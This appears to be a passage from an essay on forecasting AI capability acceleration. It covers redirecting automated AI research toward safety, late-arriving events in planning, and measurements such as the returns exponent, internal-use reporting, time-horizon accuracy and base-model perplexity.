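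Some rules can depend on AI's capability instead of the date. Li and colleagues study what happens when an AI developer moves part of its automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the blow-up. For example, moving half the workforce when λ = 1.40 makes the wait 2.6 times as long. If the share grows with capability, reaching 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times, growth becomes exponential and there is no blow-up.

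That rule depends on the returns ratio, which nobody knows well, rather than on a blow-up date. The rule also does not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues give an example in which the blow-up disappears and the share of work going to oversight approaches 100%, yet oversight keeps falling further behind AI capability.

A plan also has to work if the crucial events come late. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A government may be able to sustain an emergency measure for one year but not for ten, so the measure needs a review date as well as a trigger. Forecasters should also state whether they assume that companies and governments will deliberately slow AI development. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its latest dates, so if one happened,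 a missed date would not show that the growth model was wrong.

### Measurements that would help most

The most useful new evidence would be a direct measurement of the exponent e. After four doublings of capability, progress would be 2.9 times as fast if e = 0.39 but only 1.3 times as fast if e = 0.1. METR could test this by repeating its assessment inside Anthropic for each new generation of models, using the same method. It would also have to separate the effect of better AI from that of more computers, because both can speed up research.

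Outsiders cannot collect this evidence because companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not cover that use adequately or do not specify what companies must measure. They suggest standard reports on the share of research that AI produces, how fast efficiency improves, and how much computing, data or slow experiments hold progress back. Tracking these constraints would also give early warning of a slowdown, which determines the late end of a threshold forecast.

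More accurate time horizons would also help. In the 15-reading example, if the typical error fell from a factor of about 1.6 to about 1.2, 78% of records would show the acceleration, up from 19%. To achieve this, METR would need many more long tasks with human times that are measured rather than estimated.

According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking progress with a measure that doesn't depend on human times, the perplexity of its base models, and has published how it has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. A long, precise series like this could show whether progress in base models is speeding up. But it leaves out gains from later training, and perplexity can't fall below a certain level, because text is never fully predictable. Before using it in a forecast, someone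 would have to establish how much a given fall in perplexity speeds up research.
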